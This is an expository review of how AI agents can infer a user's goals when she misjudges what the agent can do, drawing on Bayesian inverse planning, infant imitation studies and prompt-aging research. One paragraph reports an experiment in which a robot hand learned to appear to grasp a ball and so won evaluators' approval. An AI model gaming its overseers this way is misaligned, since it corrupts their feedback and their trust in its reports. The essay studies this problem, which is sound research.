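Users who overestimate an AI's abilities can also leave out information it needs. The user who linked to a weather dataset did not list its columns, presumably expecting the assistant to look them up. The assistant had to guess the column names, even though the user needed the right ones. An agent that finds a step impossible should therefore also look for the information that step was supposed to provide.

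Sometimes most of the plan depends on the impossible step. Suppose a user asks an agent to watch a ticket site overnight and buy two seats when the price drops below £60, but the agent stops running when she closes the window. A list of current prices would be a poor substitute. She might prefer to set up a price alert, pay more now or stay at home, but the agent can't tell which from her instruction, because she thought it could watch the site overnight and she wouldn't have to choose.

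### A needless step

Users who underestimate an agent may break a task into pieces, ask for a simpler version or write out a procedure. Users who like working that way may give the same instructions, but these are much better evidence of a preference if the user knew the steps were unnecessary.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one user in five wants to look over each batch of tables however good the agent is. A user who believes that the agent drops rows after five tables will probably ask for stops whether or not she is one of these people. If she does so 90% of the time in either case, her request reveals nothing about the preference, and the chance that she has it stays at 20%. A user who knows that the agent can transcribe all forty accurately has little reason to ask for stops unless she wants them. Suppose she asks 90% of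 the time if she does and 3% of the time, out of habit, if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{wants stops} \mid \text{asks for them}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.03} \approx 0.88$$

If the agent cannot tell which kind of user it has and thinks the two are equally common, the answer is about 0.33. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Once the observer knows of one sufficient reason for an action, the action is weaker evidence for any other reason.

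### Infants, a lamp and a blanket

A well-known experiment suggests that people may reason in this way before they can talk. In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) wondered whether the infants had copied the odd action because the adult could have used her hands and chose not to. In their version, the adult pretended to be cold and put on a blanket. For some infants she held the blanket closed with both hands, and for others she left her hands free on the table. Király, Csibra and Gergely recount in *Beyond rational imitation* that 69% of the infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, compared with 21% when they were occupied.

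On the original interpretation, the blanket explained why the adult had used her head, so the infants had no reason to do so themselves. When her hands were free, they inferred that using the head must have some advantage. The constraint in the experiment was real and visible, but a false belief about an agent's abilities also makes an odd step sensible. To a user who thinks the agent loses rows, stopping after five tables makes sense, just as using her head made sense for the adult when her hands were full.

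Several teams have replicated the difference between the two conditions, but they disagree about what causes it. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found that 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. They suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracted the infants. In a further group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied, and the infants had longer to notice, yet 11 of 15 copied her. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. The result was less clear when the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction. In that group 8 of 15 copied her, which did not differ significantly from either of the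 original conditions.

Paulus and colleagues offer another explanation, based on posture. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when leaning forward, so they may find the action easier to copy from an adult who does the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations also fit those results. Posture also cannot explain why some infants copied the adult after getting used to the blanket, since her hands were underneath it.

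Some attempts have found no difference. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home or at day care. Many copied the head touch, but they did so about equally often whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. The adults did not pretend to be cold, so the children may not have seen the blanket as a reason to use the head. One of the two laboratory groups also had only ten children, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

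Király and colleagues have themselves revised the original account. They point out that it was close to unfalsifiable, because infants counted as reasoning about efficiency whether or not they copied the action. In a new experiment with 69 infants, the adult either addressed the infant, with eye contact and the infant's name, or performed the same actions without acknowledging that anyone was watching. Infants copied more when the adult's hands were free, but only if she addressed them (p = .018, against .489 when she didn't). Király and colleagues conclude that infants treat a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson, looking for what they are supposed to learn and leaving out whatever the circumstances already explain.

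Brain recordings are inconclusive. In *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions*, Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues (2018) showed 42 infants videos of people whose hands were either free or taped to a table. A brain rhythm linked to movement differed between head touches and hand touches only when the hands were free. The infants' brains therefore responded to the constraint in some way, but Langeloh and colleagues accept that attention could explain the difference.

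The inference about needless steps follows from the probabilities, whether or not infants make it. The revised account is relevant because instructions are addressed to someone. When a user goes out of her way to mention a step, the agent has some reason to think it matters to her, unless something else explains it. The infants could see the blanket, but an agent has to find the explanation in other evidence. The user may supply it by writing "so you don't lose track", or a template's date may show that it was written for an older model. But if the user has just watched the agent transcribe forty tables in one run and still asks for stops, she probably wants them.

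### When instructions outlive the model

If a capable model could follow needless steps without making the result worse, an agent could simply obey them. Researchers have tested this mostly with prompts they wrote themselves rather than old instructions from real users, and the results are mixed.

The closest example to an inherited prompt is in Khan (2025), *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. Khan wrote a set of rules to prevent mistakes that less capable models had made on school-level maths problems. One rule was to use only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, scoring 94.00% on 1,317 problems, compared with 96.36% with the plain request. In one problem, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 "at the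 same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 applied the ban on common sense literally and answered that the total could not be determined, because "the same price" might mean the same takings for the day.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Khan ran each problem once, used a single benchmark, and compared the prompts on GPT-4o with only 100 problems. Some of the worked examples are also inconsistent. For instance, one listed as a failure of the plain prompt ends with the correct answer. GPT-5 scored 94.00% both with the rules and on the bare questions, so the rules only removed the benefit of the step-by-step request.

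*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 Python programming tasks. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than its predecessor and sometimes reduced its accuracy. Qwen models continued to benefit substantially from worked examples, and the results for Mistral models were mixed. The newest GPT model tested was GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. They suggest that the effect of an old prompt depends on the model's family as well as its age.

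The most common of these instructions is probably "think step by step", or *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School concluded that this helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older and smaller ones, but makes a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that the size of the gain depends heavily on which answers are used as the baseline. Even with its reasoning mode switched off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max often wrote out its working when asked for only the final answer. Compared with those answers, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy on competition maths by 2.7 percentage points. The gain was 16.0 points when the researchers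 prevented reasoning in the baseline by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words.

Reasoning in writing is evidently still valuable, but models will often do it without being told. The best way to judge whether an old prompt still needs "think step by step" is to compare it with a prompt that doesn't mention working at all. When Ariel and colleagues gave 29 openly available models such a prompt on school-level maths problems, nearly every response was longer than a bare answer would be. Deleting the phrase would probably have done little harm to these models' performance.

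The same experiments show how an outdated prompt could do harm. Developers often include solved examples to show a model the format they want. Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, each with only its final answer, before a prompt that already asked for the answer alone. The examples almost stopped the models from reasoning. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points. But compared with a baseline in which the models had no room to reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. Examples that help a model that doesn't reason unprompted may therefore make one that does less accurate.

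Hakim's (2026) *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* seems to show the opposite, because an added instruction helped large models. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. When Hakim told seven models to answer those 115 problems briefly, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they write too much. The instruction didn't narrow the gap on reading-comprehension questions, where longer answers may have helped.

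The size of this improvement is hard to interpret. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them. The models always gave their most likely output, so the unmodified prompt would tend to reproduce the same failures, and almost any change of wording might have recovered some correct answers. Without a test of brevity on the other 1,370 problems, it is unclear how much of the gain came from brevity. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the large models in this test were particularly prone to the problem.

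For agents, an elaborate *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and working procedure, is the equivalent of a long prompt. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that complex harnesses for programming agents generally add less as models improve. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found no simple trend in 432 runs. The leading chat model did better with a light harness, but the leading reasoning model did better with a strict one. Weak models don't always benefit from guidance. According to *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), they often fail to load the relevant instructions or to follow the ones they load. So an agent cannot assume that detailed steps help weak models and hinder strong ones.

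### Details worth keeping

Detailed instructions are most clearly useful when they contain information that the model could not work out for itself. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes an experiment in which function signatures and worked examples raised correctness more than other kinds of prompt did. A signature gives a function's name and its expected inputs. No model, however capable, can guess what the rest of a project calls a function. Adding requirements does not always help, though. In another test that the review covers, almost no model wrote correct code that also met five requirements at once.

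Developers may also have reasons to keep an instruction that their current model doesn't need. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt left it out. The figure was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, so developers may be writing many requirements that models would meet anyway. But when a model was updated, the rate at which it met a requirement was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% if the prompt hadn't stated that requirement.

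This complicates the advice in the OpenAI and Anthropic guides to cut process instructions for newer models, because a developer who deletes a redundant line may find that the next version needs it. It also complicates the agent's inference. A developer may know that a line is unnecessary today and keep it in case a later version needs it. She then has no false belief to correct, and she still wants the agent to follow the line.

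### Silence about acts thought impossible

People rarely forbid what they think cannot happen. A user who believes that an agent can only read her scans has no reason to add "don't edit the originals", even if an edit would upset her. If the agent can edit them, it can't tell from her silence whether she would object.

Silence is more informative when the user knows the act is possible. Suppose half of all users would object to an agent editing their scans, and 60% of the objectors who know it can edit them say so in advance. Among users who know and say nothing, about 29% would object. Users who think editing is impossible don't mention it, so the share of silent users who would object stays at 50% in that group. An agent that treats both kinds of silence as the same mild permission will be wrong about the second group much more often than it expects.

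Such a gap could arise with a prompt like the one for Yang and colleagues' travel adviser, which includes an instruction to avoid "booking or transaction handling". Another developer, whose model could only produce text, might have left this instruction out as pointless. If someone later reuses that developer's prompt in an agent with a browser and a stored payment card, the omission matters, because the developer never decided to let an agent spend money.

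The problem grows as agents gain abilities, because each new ability allows acts that existing instructions don't mention. Old prompts are the least informative about whether users would want these acts, since the people who wrote them couldn't have considered an ability that didn't exist yet. Users of a new agent may also fail to consider an ability if they haven't heard about it. The unmentioned acts also become more serious. A text-only assistant that wrongly treats a missing prohibition as permission writes an unwanted paragraph, while an agent may delete a folder or place an order.

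Models may also be poor at filling in such gaps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models reliably met 70.7% of omitted requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that applied under particular conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Many missing prohibitions are also conditional, because they matter only if the agent reaches a situation the user didn't foresee. But Yang and colleagues tested written answers, so their figures don't show how often an agent would take a forbidden action.

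Reading silence as a prohibition would be just as wrong. Any instruction leaves most possible acts unmentioned, including harmless ones like making a backup copy, and an agent that avoided them all could do almost nothing. The agent has to use other evidence, such as what people generally object to or what the user has said about similar acts. If she tells the agent not to change her spreadsheet, she would probably object to it changing the scans too, and probably didn't mention them only because she thought they were safe.

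A user's choice of verb can raise the same question. When she writes "draft a reply to the supplier", she may be ruling out sending it, or she may be asking only for a draft because she thinks the agent has no access to her email. If the agent sent the reply, she might be alarmed, or pleased to be spared the trouble.

### Requests never made

If she would have been pleased, the instruction is missing a request. People who underestimate an agent may ask for part of what they want and do the rest by hand, or not ask at all. The agent then has even less evidence of what they want than it does with a needless step. A user who asks it to pause after every five tables has at least said that she wants all forty, but a user who adds up the columns herself may never mention totals.

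A user's requests may still show that she has a larger task in mind. She might ask for one function to be translated into another programming language, then the next, without asking for the whole program. She might paste in totals and ask the agent to check her arithmetic. In Shome and colleagues' study, some people gave an agent only the first step of a task but had the complete task in mind. A word like "first" in such a prompt would be a clue to the rest. An agent that notices such clues can mention that it could do the whole job.

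The user may instead be translating one function at a time to learn the new language, may not be allowed to share the whole program, or may not trust the agent with all of it. Telling these users what the agent can do might not change what they ask for.

An experiment could show better than chat logs how common missing requests are. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of an agent's new users what it can do, leave the others to find out for themselves, and compare what the two groups ask for. Any extra requests from the informed group would roughly measure what the others had wanted but thought impossible, although some people would probably ask for things only because the researchers had mentioned them.

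## Inferring a goal by planning inside the person's mistaken model

To judge whether a false belief explains an odd instruction, an agent has to weigh the user's goal and her beliefs together. Write $u$ for the instruction, $g$ for a goal she might have and $b$ for a set of beliefs she might hold, including her capability belief. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(g,b \mid u) \propto P(u \mid g,b)\,P(g,b)$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of that combination of goal and beliefs before the agent considers the instruction. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal and those beliefs would give this instruction. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the two terms for every combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To find the probability of a goal, it adds the probabilities of all the combinations that include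 that goal.

In belief-aware inverse planning, the agent computes the likelihood by planning. For each combination of goal and beliefs $b$, it supposes that it has that goal, works out what would be sensible if those beliefs were true, and checks how well the user's instruction fits. An agent that replaces $b$ with the true facts assumes that the user has no false beliefs.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) already included beliefs, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) jointly infers what someone believes, wants and has seen. Ruan and colleagues likewise treat the belief behind a request as something to infer from how well it explains the conversation. But a formula can include beliefs without allowing them to be false. *Grounding Language about Belief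 in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint probability of a goal and a history of beliefs, then assumes that the person knows her environment perfectly, so only the observer has anything to find out.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for people with false beliefs. In one example, someone walks across a grid of streets to find lunch and takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop that would have tempted her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop on her route without knowing it was closed. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

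Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs, level of randomness and susceptibility to temptation. They asked 40 people to explain the same walk in their own words, and another 31 to explain a walk that ended at a doughnut shop. For both walks, the program's three best kinds of explanation matched people's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. The false beliefs concern which shops are open, not what anyone is able to do.

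### The forty tables in numbers

The formula extends the earlier calculation about the forty tables by weighing every combination of goal and belief at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of users want only the finished transcription and 20% want to check the batches. Half of each group think the agent can handle only five tables at once, and the other half know it can handle all forty. A user who wants only the result and knows the true limit has a 5% chance of asking for batches of five, perhaps out of habit. Everyone else has a 90% chance of asking for them.

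| What the user wants | What she believes | Prior | Chance of the batch instruction | Product | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result | Five is the limit | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Only the result | It can do all forty | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| To check batches | Five is the limit | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| To check batches | It can do all forty | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

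The products add up to 0.56. The users who want to check account for 0.18 of that, so the probability that this user wants to check is 0.18/0.56, or about 0.32.

An interpreter who assumes that users know the agent's abilities keeps only the two rows in which they do, and gets 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82. An interpreter who is certain she thinks five is the limit keeps only the other two rows and gets 0.09/0.45, or 0.20. This is the same as the prior, because the false belief would lead her to stop whatever her goal.

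The instruction is better evidence of what she believes. The probability that she thinks five is the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

An agent doesn't have to guess the 5% and the 90%, because planning can supply them. Suppose that the user is choosing between "five at a time" and "all at once", that $\beta$ in the noisy-rationality formula is 1, and that each of the seven interruptions costs her 0.42 units of effort, or 2.94 in total. If she wants only the result and knows what the agent can do, batches just add 2.94 to her costs. Her chance of asking for them is

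$$\frac{e^{-2.94}}{1+e^{-2.94}} \approx 0.05$$

Suppose she thinks that a single run would lose rows, and that having to find and restore them would lower the value of that option by 5.14. Batches then look better by 2.20, and her chance of asking for them is $1/(1+e^{-2.20})$, or about 0.90. Her goal is the same as before, and the agent has only replaced the true transition function with the one she believes in.

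The answer depends heavily on how likely the user is to hold the false belief. If she has just watched the agent transcribe forty tables in one run, there might be a 10% chance that she still thinks five is the limit. The probability that she wants to check then rises from 0.32 to about 0.63.

The example also treats goals and beliefs as independent, which is doubtful, because people who expect missing rows have more reason to check. If 35% of them want to check, compared with 5% of those who know the true limit, the overall share is still 20%, and the probability that this user wants to check rises only slightly, to 0.36. But seven in eight of the users who want to check would hold the false belief, and many of them might no longer want to check if the agent corrected that belief.

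### Estimating what a person expects her actions to do

In the tables example, the agent starts with two possible beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, show how to estimate a person's internal model from her behavior. They study beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls, such as a player's idea of how a spacecraft falls, rather than beliefs about what an AI assistant can do. The mathematics is still relevant because both kinds of belief are about the transition function.

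The method begins with a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on sensibly. The probability that a person picks that action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, follows the noisy-rationality formula, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of $-\beta\, C(s,a)$. The scores are known as *soft Q-values*, "soft" because the person doesn't always pick the best action. They depend on the reward and on what she expects each action to do, through the *soft Bellman equation*:

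$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $T$ is the transition function, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action's score is the reward for the next step plus the value of the next state, averaged over the states the person thinks could follow. The value $V$ of a state is a little above the score of its best action. For example, if a state has two actions that score 2 and 0, its value is about 2.13.

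Most inverse reinforcement learning methods set $T$ to the true transition function and search for the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead watch a person do tasks with known rewards, such as reaching a marked square, and search for the $T$ under which her actions make sense. They rely on her choices alone because recordings of what each action did would show how the machine really works, not how she expected it to work.

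For each task, the search tries to make this sum small:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\,\text{observed}} -\log \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,a} \delta(s,a)^2$$

The first part is small when the estimated scores make her actual choices likely. In the second part, $\delta$ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, so this part is small when a person planning with $T$ could arrive at those scores. The constant $\rho$ weights the second part. Each task has its own scores, but all share one $T$. Reddy and colleagues use several tasks because too many internal models can explain behaviour on a single task.

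A system that has estimated $T$ can help someone without knowing her goal. It works out where she expected her action to lead, and performs the real action that comes closest:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^h_t)\,\|\,T^{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\big)$$

Here $a^h_t$ is the person's own input. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. If a player presses "left" to go left, but the button moves her down, the system performs whichever action takes her left.

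The system can also use the estimated $T$ to infer her goal in a new task. It runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but with her internal model in place of the true one. It can then plan for that goal using the machine's real abilities.

These two kinds of help differ when a user misjudges an AI agent. When she overestimates what the agent can do, matching the result she expected can sometimes work. For example, if she tells an agent without web access to open a link, she expects the page's text to end up in the conversation, and the agent can get it there by asking her to paste it in. But the formula always yields an action, even if the closest available result is nothing like what she expected.

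When a user underestimates the agent, matching the result she expects is no different from following her instruction literally. The user who asks for five tables expects the agent to transcribe five and pause, so an agent matching that expectation would do just that. It would consider transcribing all forty only if it inferred her goal and planned with its true abilities.

### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

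Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen, so they could check the method's inferences against them. The users tried to reach a target on a seven-by-seven grid with four direction buttons. One user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere. The other confused them differently in different places, so that it might expect "left" to go down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Each of the 49 squares was the target in one task, and training used 1,000 demonstrations per task.

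The method recovered the consistent mix-up much more easily than the one that varied from place to place, and its estimates improved as it saw more tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the estimate to results that some real button could produce. This sometimes helped with the consistent mix-up but had uneven effects with the varying one.

They then tried to infer what the user with the consistent mix-up wanted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she knew what the buttons did, failed to learn her rewards. The same algorithm learned them accurately when it used their estimate of her internal model. A competing method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than a random policy but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

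In another simulation, a user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia. The point actually kept all its speed from one step to the next, so the true value of the inertia parameter was 1. The method correctly estimated that the user believed it was 0. The point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds when the user had no help, but moved more or less straight to the target with help.

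These results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The simulated users planned almost perfectly within their false models, as the method requires, but real people may not. Reddy and colleagues therefore asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each treated as a separate task. Everyone played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order.

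Reddy and colleagues couldn't observe players' beliefs about gravity directly, so they searched for the version of the game's physics in which people's actual play would have made the most sense. That version ran more slowly than the real game. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity and crashed as a result.

With help, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). They also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

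| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to instructions. Although the system replaced some of the players' inputs with others, their agreement that it carried out their actions didn't change significantly, and their agreement that it carried out their *intended* actions nearly doubled.

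It is less clear whether the players held the belief the method attributed to them. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average with help, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player thinks about gravity. The actions of a player who understood the physics but reacted too slowly would also seem more sensible in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. Their experiment compared help only with no help. Testing a version that simply slowed the craft would have shown how much of the improvement came from modelling the players' beliefs.

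According to the appendix of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the help each participant received was initially based on an internal model estimated from earlier participants' unassisted play. The researchers checked afterwards that the participant's own play led to the same model. The models may have matched because the players all shared one misconception, or because the method could detect only something as broad as the speed of the game. The internal models had at most seven parameters in the tasks with continuous movement, and a model of a user's beliefs about everything an AI agent can do would need far more.

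### Changing beliefs and mistaken feedback

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays the same throughout their study. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, drop this assumption. They recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures, and trained a neural network to predict how the experience would change their internal models. As in Reddy and colleagues' work, these models are beliefs about how a controlled machine responds. A robot could then use the predictions to choose movements that would teach people how it worked.

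Ten other people steered the robot arm around four points on a table. Software made the arm drift to one side, and in half of the trials the robot adjusted people's commands to teach them about the drift. The robot began by exaggerating the drift. People's commands were closer to ideal when the robot was teaching (p = 0.001). Tian and colleagues had no direct measure of what people believed, so they used the quality of the commands as a stand-in, but better commands can also come from habit.

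Players in the Lunar Lander study could keep their false beliefs because the system made the craft behave more as they expected, whereas Tian and colleagues' robot tried to correct such beliefs. If an assistant makes a user's mistaken instruction succeed without mentioning the mistake, she may be just as mistaken next time. Mentioning it may get a better instruction. If the user is learning during the conversation, the assistant should also give less weight to what her first messages implied about her beliefs, since she may have changed her mind by the tenth.

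Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for tasks with known rewards by estimating the reward and the internal model together. Their prior for the internal model $\hat{P}$ is

$$P(\hat{P}) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum \log \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\Big)$$

where the sum covers every step in the recorded demonstrations. The number $\lambda$ sets how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are likely to be. When it is 0, any internal model is as likely as any other. When it is large, only models that predict what really happened are plausible. An AI agent could use a similar setting for its users, with a higher value for an experienced developer than for someone who has never used an agent.

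On simulated robots, Wei and colleagues' algorithms did better than the best existing methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings. Their policies were most robust when the researchers assumed that the demonstrator's beliefs were highly accurate. This result is useful for learning from experts, but it is weak evidence about how well the method would work with people who are badly mistaken.

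Planning inside the user's model can also reveal things she may want but never mentioned. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks to be taken to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre on the way. She may have been looking forward to both but not asked for them because they seemed unavoidable. Tulli and colleagues call a state that every route to the goal must pass through a *bottleneck*. Their method finds the bottlenecks in each model the user might have and treats them as things she might want. If a single plan can include them all, the agent follows it without asking her. Otherwise, it asks her about as few bottlenecks as it can.

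The same reasoning applies when people judge an AI's work after the event. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp and the evaluators approved. A system that takes this approval at face value learns to put its hand in front of balls. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator thought had happened. In their model, a person's rating of what she observes, $o$, is

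$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how far she believes that a feature $\omega$, such as "the ball is in the hand", is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much she likes it. If she believes that the ball is in the hand and gives a rating of 1, the system learns that she likes grasping, even though no grasp took place. The work is purely theoretical. It also concerns beliefs about what an AI has done, which can be false even if the evaluator knows exactly what it is able to do.

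### Instructions as part of a joint plan

Unlike a player pressing a button, a user giving an instruction is describing what someone else should do, so the assistant has to interpret the instruction by considering a plan for both the user and itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which models the user as making a joint plan and putting some of it into words.

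For each goal $g$, CLIPS works out a joint policy $\pi$ that covers the user's actions and the assistant's. It then updates the probability of each goal and policy with everything the user does and says:

$$P(g,\pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)\; P(a^h_t \mid s_t,\pi)$$

Here $u_t$ is what she says at step $t$, if anything, and $a^h_t$ is what she does. To score a sentence, CLIPS lists the short commands that could summarise the plan, such as handing over a blue key. A language model then estimates how likely someone is to express each command with that sentence.

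The formula has no term for the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS treated those actions as part of the user's plan, it might infer from the assistant's not having moved yet that she wanted something she could do without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this error by treating the assistant's actions as interventions from outside her plan, which provide no evidence about her goal.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles and 25 household tasks. In the puzzles, the user wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. In the household tasks, the user and assistant set a table or collect ingredients, and there are 6 to 12 possible goals. The instructions were often vague or incomplete. In one household task, the user put out three plates and asked for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. In one puzzle, the user asked for a red key but needed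 two red keys to reach the gem, and CLIPS picked up both.

The comparison systems used only her words, used only her actions, or carried out the request literally in the most efficient way. The table gives the average probability that each system assigned to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS:

| Method | True goal, puzzles | True goal, household | Plan length, puzzles | Plan length, household |
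|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal execution | not measured | not measured | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Guessing among four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so a user's movements alone helped little in inferring which gem she wanted. They helped much more when combined with her words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's probabilities for the goals correlated with people's average judgments at 0.93. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored only 0.29 on the puzzles, but this is a poor guide to current models.

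CLIPS had advantages that an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The researchers gave it a complete list of possible goals, and it could consider every one. It helped a simulated user who followed a joint plan as long as CLIPS seemed to be cooperating. Many requests to chat assistants also come without any visible actions, so a chat assistant may be closer to the version of CLIPS that used only words, although earlier messages and shared files can partly make up for the missing actions.

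### Where a false capability belief would enter

CLIPS assumes that the user knows what the assistant can do. It has only one description of the world, and uses it both to work out her plan and to choose how to help. A false capability belief could affect any of the parts of this description that cover the assistant:

- The set of actions available to the assistant, which a user may think is larger or smaller than it is.
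- The transition function, which covers what those actions lead to. The belief that an agent drops rows after five tables belongs here.
- The costs of the assistant's actions. A user who thinks that the assistant is slow at opening doors may open them herself.

CLIPS already allows for some uncertainty about costs. In the puzzles it considers four sets of costs, and in two of them opening a door costs the assistant five times as much as in the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added these sets because a user might want to do more or less of the work than the most efficient plan would give her. But CLIPS also uses the costs it infers from a request to decide how to help. If the user wrongly thought that doors were hard for the assistant to open, CLIPS would tend to avoid opening them.

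A belief-aware version would need both the user's own description, including any mistakes, and an accurate one. It would use hers to estimate how likely she was to say and do what she did given each possible goal, and from that, how probable each goal is. It would then use the accurate description to decide what to do.

In a hypothetical puzzle, a blue gem lies behind a red door. The assistant can open the door, but the user thinks it can only carry keys, so she asks it to bring her the red key so that she can open the door herself. CLIPS would treat this request as unlikely from someone who wanted the blue gem, because asking the assistant to open the door takes fewer steps. It would therefore lower the probability of the blue gem and raise that of some other gem that she would need the key herself to reach. The interpreter in the tables example that arrives at 0.82 makes the same mistake.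 A belief-aware version would still rate the blue gem as likely, and could open the door.

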